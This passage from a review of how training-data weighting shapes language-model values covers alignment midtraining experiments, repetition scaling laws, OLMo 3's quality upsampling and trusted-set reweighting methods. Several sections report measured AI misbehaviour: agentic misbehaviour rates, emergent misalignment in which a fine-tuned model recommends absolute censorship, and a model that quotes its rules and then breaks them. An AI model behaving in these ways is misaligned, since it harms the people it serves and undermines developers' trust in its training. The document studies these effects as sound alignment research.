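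The same paper's replication of an experiment from Li, Wichers and colleagues supports this reading. It used Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and measured how often the model misbehaved while carrying out tasks as an agent. In this case, all the fine-tuning examples demonstrated the intended values until the researchers replaced some with contrary ones. Replacing 2% raised misbehaviour from 6% to 31% in the midtrained model, and from 44% to 65% in one without midtraining. The documents still made a large difference, but the rise to 31% is far more than a 2% share would suggest. With 20% contrary examples, the midtrained model misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the original model before either kind of training.

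### Rules that fine-tuning did not show

The more ambitious hope for midtraining is that a model will follow principles that appear only in its midtraining documents. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the Charter's seven clauses out of fine-tuning: the limit of three voyages a week and a tie-breaker. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses, and every fine-tuning example followed the Charter.

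All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, even the one midtrained on ordinary text, so the documents were unnecessary for those clauses. On the two missing clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the Charter documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, chose correctly 37% of the time with them and 26% without. The documents helped both models, but neither followed the missing clauses often enough for a developer to rely on it.

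Much of the gain seems to come from documents that work through an example. About half of the documents worked through a specific case, from the list of crews to the final choice, and the rest described the practice in general terms. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the full set of documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65% after neutral fine-tuning, while an equal amount of text without worked examples raised them only to 37%. Removing only the worked examples of the two missing clauses also reduced the benefit on those clauses in both larger models.

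A second invented setting gave a similar result. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. They fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its new rules, then tested whether the models followed four others. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 50% after 1,024 examples. The comparison model, which had not been trained on the documents, almost never used them, so midtraining still had a lasting effect. But fine-tuning on some of the rules made the model use the others less, not more as hoped.

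The effect of the Charter documents also depends on the post-training method. Baines and colleagues also trained a 26-billion-parameter model on neutral voyages using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. The model with Charter documents then followed the Charter only 8 points more often than the comparison model, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. The gap was larger with ordinary fine-tuning, but the paper gives two figures for it, 34 points in the text and 20 in the full results. When the model could reason in writing first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

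### Nominal weight and influence

These experiments have in common that the number of tokens was a poor guide to their effect. A single training step shows why. A step on example $i$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,w_i\nabla\ell_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w_i$ is the weight and $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss. If $B$ is some behaviour, such as the probability of choosing the aligned action, the step changes it by approximately

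$$\Delta B\approx-\eta\,w_i\,\nabla B\cdot\nabla\ell_i.$$

The weight is only one of the three factors. The third measures how much learning the example also changes the behaviour. It can be large for an example that resembles the test, and it is zero for one whose lesson is unrelated to the test. Later training steps can reverse the change, so an example's lasting influence depends on what comes after it.

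Timing affects both the learning rate applied to the added documents and their share of the training data. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining, the learning rate fell to 4% of its peak by the end, then rose again for midtraining and once more for the extra stage. The added documents made up half of the tokens in that extra stage, compared with 1% when they were spread throughout training, and no later training diluted them. As a result, 500 million tokens at the end changed the model's behavior more, for better or worse, than 5.5 billion spread over the whole of training.

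Post-training changed that order. The model trained on aligned documents throughout then did best, at 13%, followed by the extra-stage model at 15% and the midtraining model at 24%. It had been trained on eleven times as many aligned documents as either of the others, so its small lead is not good evidence that starting early is better. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for a comparison with an ordinary pretrained model that is trained on the same documents afterwards. The extra-stage model comes close to that, and it did nearly as well with far less training on aligned documents. Korbak and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for starting early when they labelled personal data.

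The format of the added documents may also matter. Tice and colleagues tried adding 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. This reduced misalignment much less than adding 500 million tokens of aligned documents in midtraining, even though it was more text. Most of the words in a novel are about the plot, the scenery and other characters. The stories also rarely put the AI in high-stakes situations like those in the test, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from format and how much from subject.

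The 164 examples in the stress test had the advantages of coming last in training, matching the test's answer format, and showing exactly the choice that the test measured. The fine-tuning also used ten times the learning rate of midtraining, but the two rates are hard to compare because fine-tuning trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A group of documents' share of the tokens is easy to calculate, but it therefore doesn't measure how much the group affects the model. To measure that, a developer has to train with and without the group and compare the results.

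### Documents about animal welfare

An independent study found the same weakness with a different value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) aimed to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model more considerate of animals. They chose this value partly because developers rarely train for it, so other safety training is less likely to interfere.

One copy of the model learned from about 3,000 synthetic reports and policy documents that presented compassion for animals as something helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop. A second copy learned from a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both were then fine-tuned on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives their scores on 26 questions about animal welfare. Another language model graded the answers.

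| Unrelated fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a much stronger effect at first, but they also supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), because the model trained on questions and answers learned only from the answers. The early lead may be due as much to the amount of text as to its form.

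The lead then disappeared, for two reasons. The first model lost most of its advantage within 2,500 unrelated examples, even though this later training used a lower learning rate. The second model improved by 10 points between 2,500 and 5,000 examples without learning anything more about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this was related to differences in how the two sets of questions and answers were structured. The improvement also suggests that the score partly reflects how well a model answers questions in general.

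Some of the effect lasted. In a separate test, the model trained on animal documents showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. This difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents largely persisted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the disagreement, since they added documents to a model that had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues added theirs earlier. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from the base version of Llama in another experiment, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced the compassion scores. The amount of text may also explain some of the difference, since even the late versions in *Alignment Pretraining*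 had about 100 times as many tokens of added documents as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

The score also depended on which model wrote the documents. Using the same templates, documents written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for documents by Grok and 38.4% for documents by Claude. The researchers took this as a sign that Gemini writes better training data. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own way of writing.

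### What the two sides make of it

Tice's team and Baines's team disagree mainly about how much protection the documents add. Neither claims that documents alone can make a model safe. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers shape values in pretraining as well as in post-training. They point out that the documents require no new training method and are cheap, with some of theirs costing about $500 per billion tokens. When they continued training their finished models on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, the misalignment rates stayed about the same.

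When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four developed emergent misalignment, and none consistently resisted it better than the others. For example, after fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, later described a follow-up that explains bad behaviour to the model in advance, a form of inoculation. He called the results modestly positive and said the method was not yet ready for production. He still thinks, on preliminary evidence, that simple midtraining helps today's models a lot.

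Evidence from AI companies is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up Tice and colleagues' work. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. They also cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, in which documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behaviour as an agent, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning.

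Baines and colleagues admit that their methods may differ from those of leading companies, and they expect the companies' methods to be better. They ran most versions only once, mainly in a single invented setting, and their general post-training used about a tenth as much data as OLMo 3's. More thorough post-training might protect the documents' effect or erase it. The researchers ask companies to publish more about their methods, since outsiders cannot settle the question without that information.

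In *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong poster also worried that if the documents accidentally taught a model to be paranoid, for instance, that character might be harder to remove than one learned in post-training, just as a good one would be. A commenter argued in reply that a model with a good start is less likely to resent its training than one that acquires its values later. The poster accepted that the evidence for the worry was weak, but thought developers should study it before using the method on a larger scale.

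## Repeating a small set of documents many times

A developer with a few good documents about how an AI should behave may want them to influence training more than their length would allow. The simplest way is upsampling, in which $k$ copies of a document give it a weight of $k$. Later copies teach the model less than the first, because it has already learned part of the text. After being trained on enough copies, the model can reproduce the document word for word. Memorising it uses some of the model's capacity, which can make the model worse at predicting everything else.

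### A tenth of the tokens, half the model

Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic measured this damage in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as a model half its size, even though 90% of the tokens it read were unique. The models read 100 billion tokens, and the 100 copies of a 100-million-token text made up 10 billion of them, or 10%. By Kish's formula, the 90.1 billion distinct tokens had an effective sample size of about 9.2 billion.

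Repeating documents disproportionately damaged induction heads, the parts of a language model that copy patterns from earlier in a text. If an unusual name appears twice, they can usually predict what follows the second mention from what followed the first, even in text the model has never seen. The damage suggests that the model had come to rely more on memory and less on rules that apply to new text.

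The damage was greatest at a moderate number of copies. The repeated share was fixed at 10%, so fewer copies meant a larger set of documents. A large set repeated a few times is too much to memorise, so the model keeps learning general patterns. A tiny set repeated thousands of times is easy to memorise and takes up little capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage peaks between these extremes, where the model can memorise the set but needs much of its capacity to do so.

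*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found the same peak in newer models, again with 10% of the tokens repeated. A model with 34 million parameters did worst at about 1,400 copies, and one with 344 million did worst at about 155. The loss on new text rose by only 1% to 4%, but reducing loss even slightly takes a lot of computation. At its worst, the larger model did no better than one trained without repetition using 67% of the computation.

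Kish's formula does not predict this peak. When 10% of the training tokens come from documents repeated $R$ times, the effective sample size is the total number of tokens divided by $0.9+0.1R$. This keeps falling as $R$ rises, but the models partly recovered at the highest repeat counts.

The most damaging number of copies was almost inversely proportional to model size. For 800 million parameters, Chudnovsky and colleagues' formula gives about 66 copies, not far from the 100 in the Anthropic experiment. For 7 billion it gives about 8, which is within the range that developers use, but that is a long extrapolation. Above about 60 billion parameters, the formula gives less than one copy, which is impossible, and the researchers warn against using it for exact predictions at that scale. They also reproduced the peak in damage in a linear regression that could use only some of the relevant variables,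 so the peak may not depend on anything peculiar to language models.

### How repeated text loses value

Repeating all the data a few times does much less harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, a model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model had after one pass over 178 billion tokens.

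They summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. If a model reads $U$ unique tokens once and then repeats them $r$ times, the data is worth

$$D'=U+U\,r^*\left(1-e^{-r/r^*}\right)$$

new tokens, where $r^*$ is about 15. Four passes mean three repetitions, so $r$ is 3.

| Passes | Worth in new text, as a multiple of $U$ | Average value of a repeated token |
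|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 7 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 15% |

According to the formula, repeating a text can't make it worth more than 16 times its length in new text, so a nominal weight of 100 is worth about 16. The formula can't describe harmful repetition, because $D'$ never falls as repetitions increase. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it badly underestimated the loss of models that began to get worse partway through training, such as those that made 44 passes over the data.

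Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the harm directly. They compared repeated training with training on the same number of new tokens, and found that the increase in loss depends mainly on

$$z=\frac{(R-1)N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of passes, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of unique tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) had already used the same ratio as a penalty for repetition. In Chai and Xiong's main experiments, the loss rose by about $0.0203\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte, a measure of how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text.

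This ratio helps to reconcile the two earlier results. Four passes over 5 unique tokens per parameter give a $z$ of 0.6 and raise the loss by about 0.01 bits per byte, which is hard to notice. In the Anthropic experiment, the repeated set had only one token for every eight parameters, so its $z$ was $99\times8$, or 792. The formula for the loss increase does not apply directly to that case, because it overstated the damage about fourfold when Chai and Xiong repeated only part of the data, and they tested no more than 32 copies. But the ratio still shows why repeating a small set is so much riskier than repeating a whole corpus.

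Chai and Xiong's results are less favourable to repetition than those of Muennighoff and colleagues. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula, the average value of a repeated token falls to half that of a new one after about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong put the halfway point at four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for 300 tokens per parameter. Their models had at most 2 billion parameters and were trained without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters during training and reduces the harm from repetition. In their experiments, a second pass was nearly as good as new text at every training length.

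Training on each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the passes out. Repeating more documents fewer times also helped. In one test, repeating a larger set twice was slightly better than repeating a smaller one four times, although both added the same number of extra copies.

### Repeating one kind of text among others

A developer who wants to emphasise certain documents will usually repeat only those and train on the rest of the data once. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested this with mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medical text, each mixed with ordinary web pages. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so every extra copy replaced web text. The loss on new mathematical text was lowest at about five copies, and the other three kinds of text reached their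 best results with fewer. Varying the amount of unique text from 2.5% to 10% of the total made almost no difference.

The best number of repetitions rose slightly with model size when the total amount of training text grew in proportion. When Chai and Xiong instead trained models of different sizes on the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. A fixed set of documents about values would not grow with the model either, so a number of repetitions that works in a small model may be too high for a large one.

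The two teams also propose conflicting rules for which texts can bear more repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues found that texts that models predict well can bear more. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text, as measured by how often each token occurs, suffered more from repetition, and code suffered the most. Neither team tested documents about values, so a developer would have to test those separately.

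Such a test can mislead if it trains on fewer tokens but draws them from the same set of documents. For example, if the full run would repeat the set ten times, a test with a tenth of the tokens and the same mixture would read it only once and miss any harm from repetition. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) recommends shrinking the set as well, so that each document appears as often as it would in the full run. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from an AI company, describes a similar correction. With that correction, performance fell considerably when low-quality text was used for more than two passes, while high-quality text remained useful for up to four. Earlier studies had recommended up to 50 passes for some high-quality text.

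### The cap of seven in OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the model's developers repeated better web pages more often, a method called quality-aware upsampling. They first removed duplicates, because a page that appears many times in a web crawl gets extra weight that nobody chose. Exact copies made up 67% of the documents in their crawl, and removing these and near-copies left 9.7 billion of 38.7 billion documents.

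They then sorted the pages into 24 topics and used a classifier to divide each topic into 20 tiers of quality. They discarded the bottom 40% of each topic. For the rest, the number of copies rises with the quality percentile $x$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$f(x)=C(x-0.4)^p\,e^{\lambda(x-0.4)}.$$

For each topic, software searches for values of $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ that supply the required number of tokens while repeating the top tier at most seven times on average.

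The cap limits the influence of the highest-scoring pages, as trimming does in a survey. But each topic's total must still match its target, so lowering the top tier's weight raises the weights of other tiers. This makes the cap more like Deville and Särndal's calibration with limits than like NAEP's trimming, which discards the excess weight.

Suppose a topic must supply exactly as many tokens as it contains. If $\lambda$ is 0 and the top tier reaches the cap, the best five tiers have weights of 7, 4.9, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.3. The top 5% of pages then supply 35% of the tokens, and the effective sample size is about 22% of the topic's original text. These weights are uneven, but no single page has much influence because even the top tier contains very many pages.

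The report says only that the developers "empirically determined" the cap of seven, and none of their three validation experiments compares it with other caps. One experiment trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to compare the whole method with keeping only the best pages and repeating them all equally. The table gives the loss in bits per byte (lower is better) on three groups of tests.

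| Web pages used | Copies of each page | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Top 60%, better pages repeated more | Up to 7 | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Graduated weights gave the best results on all three, so the experiment supports using the sloping curve. It doesn't show whether a cap of five or ten would have worked better. Eleven copies of the top 5% gave the worst result on question answering but the best of the equal-weight results on mathematics, so the right cap may depend on what the developer wants the model to learn.

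The developers also avoided repeating any whole source more than about four to seven times. In the final mixture, the average weight was 4.5 for mathematical web pages and 3.0 for code. Wikipedia had a weight of only 0.7, despite its reputation for quality.

### Importance resampling, with one copy at most

A developer with a large enough pool of text may not need to repeat documents. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that, when selecting billions of tokens from a pool of trillions, the best strategy was to take the highest-scoring documents once each. DSIR, the method in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), also uses each document at most once, but chooses documents by their importance weights. It requires a sample of the kind of text the developer wants and a large pool to search.

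DSIR first breaks each text into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. For example, "Alice is eating" contains three words and two pairs. To save memory, it assigns them all to 10,000 numbered buckets, so some unrelated words share a bucket. It then counts how often each bucket occurs in the target sample and in the pool. If $p_j$ and $q_j$ are bucket $j$'s shares of the two, and a document contains $z_j$ items from that bucket, the document's importance weight is

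$$w=\prod_j\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right)^{z_j}.$$

Finally, DSIR draws documents at random with chances that depend on these weights, and never draws the same document twice.

The last rule matters because multiplying so many ratios can produce enormous weights. If a passage has 300 words and word pairs, each 5% more common in the target than in the pool, its weight is $1.05^{300}$, or about 2.3 million. Multiplying the loss by that number would make training unstable, and drawing with replacement could fill the dataset with copies of a few passages. DSIR almost certainly chooses the passage, but includes it only once.

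The drawback is that the selected text may not match the target exactly. DSIR selects documents by adding a random number to the logarithm of each weight and keeping the documents with the highest totals. These random numbers typically vary by about 1.3, while the logarithm of 2.3 million is 14.6. When weights differ this much, the random numbers hardly affect the ranking, and DSIR mostly picks the documents with the highest weights. If the pool contains few suitable documents, DSIR must also fill the remaining places with less suitable ones.

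Xie and colleagues used DSIR to select text for further training of RoBERTa on eight classification tasks. The average score was 83.8, compared with 82.6 for randomly selected text and 83.5 for text chosen by experts. In a separate experiment with models trained from scratch, DSIR improved GLUE scores by 2 to 2.5 points over random selection and a common filtering method. The choice of target had a larger effect, since selecting text for the least suitable of the eight tasks lowered the score by 6% on average.

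Word counts are a poor guide to the values a text expresses. "The assistant deceived the user" and "the user deceived the assistant" share all five words and three of their four pairs of adjacent words. DSIR could find more text about honesty, but it would have difficulty separating text that favours honesty from text that doesn't.

### Repeating a text or rewriting it

Instead of repeating a small set of documents about values many times, developers can write many different documents with the same content. The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses facts rather than values. *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports the results of training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

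| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Ten different versions worked best, but most of the improvement came from rewriting the text once. Replacing ten copies of one rewritten version with ten different versions added only 1.5 points. A rewritten text may be clearer or easier to learn from than the original. OLMo 3's developers found that rewritten mathematical web pages improved mathematics scores about three times as much per token as the originals. But the style of rewriting matters, since four of the five styles in another synthetic collection they tested did worse than natural text.

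Varying only the form of the text helps less. Chai and Xiong split the same words into different tokens on each pass. This made the model worse with four passes or fewer and better with eight or more. After 16 passes, the varied splitting lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte, but the heavy repetition still harmed the model.

There is less evidence about values. Baines and colleagues followed the usual practice for synthetic documents by breaking a single statement of the intended values into parts and writing many documents about each part, varying the type of document and the situation. They also repeated the documents, but did not compare repeating documents with writing more varied ones. Repetition may be the better choice in fine-tuning, where Kopiczko and colleagues found that a model could learn more from many passes over a small set of worked solutions than from one pass over a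 larger set.

In pretraining, a small set would need far more copies than these experiments support. If the documents total 1 million tokens and the developer wants them to make up 0.1% of a run of 1 trillion, the run would need 1,000 copies. With 250 rewritten versions of the set, the model would train on each only four times. Some of the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* cost $500 per billion tokens, and at that rate all 250 versions would cost about $125. Checking them would cost more, since a mistake in the original could appear in every version and rewriting can introduce new ones. For this reason, Kimi K2's developers compared each rewritten passage with its source, and they rewrote each of their large collections at most twice.

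## Learning the weights from a small trusted set

In the methods described so far, a person chooses either the weights or the rule that sets them, such as OLMo 3's cap of seven copies. A developer can instead collect a small set of examples that show the intended behaviour and let an algorithm find weights that make the model do well on them. These trusted examples serve the same purpose as the known totals in survey calibration.

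Finding the weights is a two-level optimisation problem. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ and $L_T(\theta)$ the average loss on the trusted set. The algorithm looks for

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ L_T\big(\theta^*(w)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The inner level trains a model on the weighted data. The outer level adjusts the weights to lower the trained model's loss on the trusted set. Solving this directly would mean training a new model for every set of weights, so practical methods approximate the solution.

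This method differs from calibration in two ways. The trusted set is itself a small sample, unlike a census, which counts everyone. Calibration also keeps the new weights as close as possible to the starting ones, and this formula has no such constraint. With 150,000 weights to choose and only 3,000 trusted examples, an algorithm can find weights that fit chance patterns in the trusted set.

### Putting the trusted examples in the prompt

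Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, avoid the inner training by using a symmetry in Bayes' rule. Under an independence assumption, learning from a training example makes the trusted set easier to predict by exactly as much as learning from the trusted set makes that example easier to predict. The second quantity is much cheaper to estimate, because a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. An example's score is therefore the drop in its loss when the trusted examples are in the prompt:

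$$s_i=\ell(y_i\mid x_i)-\ell(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{trusted examples}),$$

where $x_i$ is the question and $y_i$ the answer. They call this the in-context approximation. To keep the prompt short, they include only the three trusted examples most similar to the one they are scoring. Within each training batch, they then turn the scores into weights:

$$w_i=\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}.$$

The best example in the batch gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0. In one experiment, the procedure added about 1.5% to the training time.

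They tested it with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows how often the model trained on reweighted data beat one trained on unweighted data, for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | Trusted set of higher-quality examples | Trusted set from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71–83% | 79–85% |
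| DPO | 61–65% | 70–80% |
| SimPO | 62–66% | 63–94% |

These rates measure resemblance to a reference answer more than quality. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to pick the answer closer to the reference in content, length and style, even if it was not the better one. In one experiment, the trusted set was internet users' answers to questions about sports, and these answers were often very short. One question was whether being little is an advantage in any sport, and the reference answer was a jockey. The reweighted model replied only "Polo", while the unweighted model suggested wrestling in a full sentence.

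Much of the gain in that experiment came from the trusted examples themselves. The table shows the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the reference answers.

| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All the data, including the trusted set, without weights | 16.7 |
| All the data, with weights | 11.2 |
| All the data except the trusted set, with weights | 14.1 |
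| Trusted set only | 12.4 |

A developer with these 3,000 trusted examples could have got most of the benefit by training on them alone. Weighting the rest of the data added a smaller improvement.

The method was more clearly useful against errors in the training data. Zhang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the worked solutions in a set of school mathematics problems and kept 1,000 correct ones as the trusted set. Ordinary training on the corrupted data reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 53%. With reweighted training on the same data, the model reached 80%, close to the 82% it reached with clean data.

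A noisy or unrepresentative trusted set could make the model generalise poorly. The method also takes a lot of computation when a model keeps generating new answers during training, because each one needs a score.

### One weight for each dataset

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learn weights for a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Their method is closer to calibration because it penalises weights for moving away from a starting value:

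$$\min_w\ L_T\big(\theta^*(w)\big)+\beta\sum_i\left(w_i-w_i^0\right)^2,\qquad w_i^0=e^{u_i-\gamma q_i}.$$

$u_i$ measures how much the model's predictions vary when dropout switches off different parts of the network, and $q_i$ measures how far the average prediction is from the recorded rating. The starting weight $w_i^0$ is therefore high for examples where the predictions vary a lot, and low where they vary little but are far from the recorded rating. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment for disagreement.

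To avoid repeated training, DORM updates two copies of the reward model side by side. Both learn from the weighted data, but only one also learns from the trusted set. If that copy has the lower loss on a piece of training data, DORM raises the weight of that data. The in-context approximation uses the same comparison, but with a prompt instead of training. DORM raised the time for one pass through the data from 2.4 to 3.5 hours.

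The formula gives each example its own weight, but to save computation the researchers used one weight per dataset. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples from five datasets, with 3,500 more as the trusted set. The model scored 90.2% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training on all 53,500 examples. Using the starting weights alone gave 86.4%, and learning the weights without those starting values gave 89.1%, so most of the improvement came from the trusted set.

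A single weight per dataset can't separate good examples from bad ones within it. When the researchers reversed 10,000 of the 50,000 training preferences at random, the score of a smaller DORM model fell from 69.5% to 65.6%. With ordinary training, the score fell from 66.8% to 62.0%, so the weights prevented only about a fifth of the drop.

### Differentiating through training

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) calculate the metagradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the trusted loss after many training steps. They start with every weight at 1, train for a segment of the run, often a tenth, and calculate the metagradient for that segment. They then raise the weights whose increase would lower the trusted loss, lower the others, and continue with the next segment. After the last segment, they restart with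 a fresh model but keep the weights. Some older methods calculate the effect of only one training step, and Driss and colleagues found that very short segments worked much worse.

They tested the method on reward models with 0.5 billion parameters, using 155,577 preference pairs from Arena, a platform where people compare AI models' answers. The trusted set was 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified people or checked for correctness. Without weights, the loss on similar test pairs was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 that comes from guessing. With learned weights it fell to 0.557.

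A separate weight for each pair is useless for new data. Driss and colleagues therefore also trained a small weighting model that predicts a pair's weight from its text. An existing model turns the prompt and the two answers into a list of 4,608 numbers, $\phi$, and the weight is

$$w=\log\left(1+e^{a\cdot\phi+b}\right).$$

Only the 4,608 coefficients in $a$ and the constant $b$ need training. The formula keeps weights positive, and large weights grow in proportion to the score $a\cdot\phi+b$ rather than exponentially, as they do in reward-weighted regression. A score of 5 gives a weight of about 5, whereas an exponential would give 148.

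The weighting model did about as well as separate weights. Driss and colleagues trained it with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, then froze it and used it to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It improved all three, including when most of their training pairs had not been used to train the weighting model. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) had reported that a learned weighting model could transfer to language models of other sizes.

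The target can also be an aggregate figure, which brings the method closer to calibration. Driss and colleagues learned weights that made the reward model's average scores reproduce the ranking of AI models produced by Arena's votes. Across nine held-out groups of AI models, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Training the reward model directly on the ranking worked worse than using no weights, perhaps because a ranking gives little information about individual answers.

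A small trusted set can be more useful for choosing other training data than as training data itself. Driss and colleagues divided a fixed number of science pairs between training and the trusted set, and the best result always came from keeping 250 as the trusted set and training on the rest. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that a trusted set can be too small to teach a task but large enough to identify which other data teaches it. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the best possible subset, which a real one may not do.

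### Online weighting and offline selection

Zhao and colleagues, who argued for loss weighting over filtering in data curation, call their method ADAPT. It adjusts the learning rate for each example during training according to a similarity score. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as similarity to a small validation set. ADAPT therefore uses an example's similarity to trusted examples as a substitute for measuring how training on it affects the model's performance on them.

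In both pretraining and instruction tuning, ADAPT beat methods that select or mix the data before training. It also beat earlier online methods, so recalculating the weights during training cannot be the only reason for its lead. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a shift from emphasizing broad patterns early in training to emphasizing finer distinctions later.

Selecting examples can work almost as well as weighting them. With the in-context scores, a model trained on only the top quarter of examples won 48.7% of comparisons with the reweighted model. Models trained on the top half or the top tenth won only about 40%. A model trained with scores recalculated five times instead of once won 52.8%. In this test, the main advantage of weighting was that the developer did not have to find the right cut-off.

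### How concentrated the weights became

None of the three papers in the table reports an effective sample size.

| Method | What gets a weight | Limits on the weights | What the paper reports about their spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context approximation | Each example | Between 0 and 1 in each batch | Average scores by topic |
| DORM | Each of five datasets | Penalty for leaving the starting weights | Average weight of each dataset |
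| Metagradients | Each preference pair | No negative weights, no stated maximum | Density plots |

DORM's final dataset weights were only moderately uneven, at about 0.32, 0.31, 0.24, 0.07 and 0.06. If every example has its dataset's weight, the 50,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 40,000.

The in-context approximation limits each weight to a maximum of 1, but a few examples can still hold most of the total weight. Suppose a batch has 16 examples with evenly spaced scores. Their weights run from 0 to 1, and the effective sample size is 11.6. If 15 scores are instead evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and the other is 10, the outlier gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0.1 or less, so the effective sample size falls to 2.9. Capping unusual scores before calculating the weights would prevent this.

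Concentrating training on a few pairs can greatly increase the test loss, as Driss and colleagues found when they compared their approach with three older selection methods. These methods scored each pair by its estimated effect on the trusted loss. The researchers kept the best-scoring pairs and repeated them to fill the original number of training steps. When they kept 90% of the pairs, the test loss was between 0.62 and 0.64. When they kept only the top 10% and repeated each pair ten times, it was between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing.

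The selected pairs were also unusual. People preferred the shorter answer in 81% of the pairs in one method's top 10%, compared with 40% in the full data. The reward model may have learned to judge answers by their length, although this comparison cannot separate that effect from the harm of repetition.

### Deleting, repairing or keeping faulty pairs

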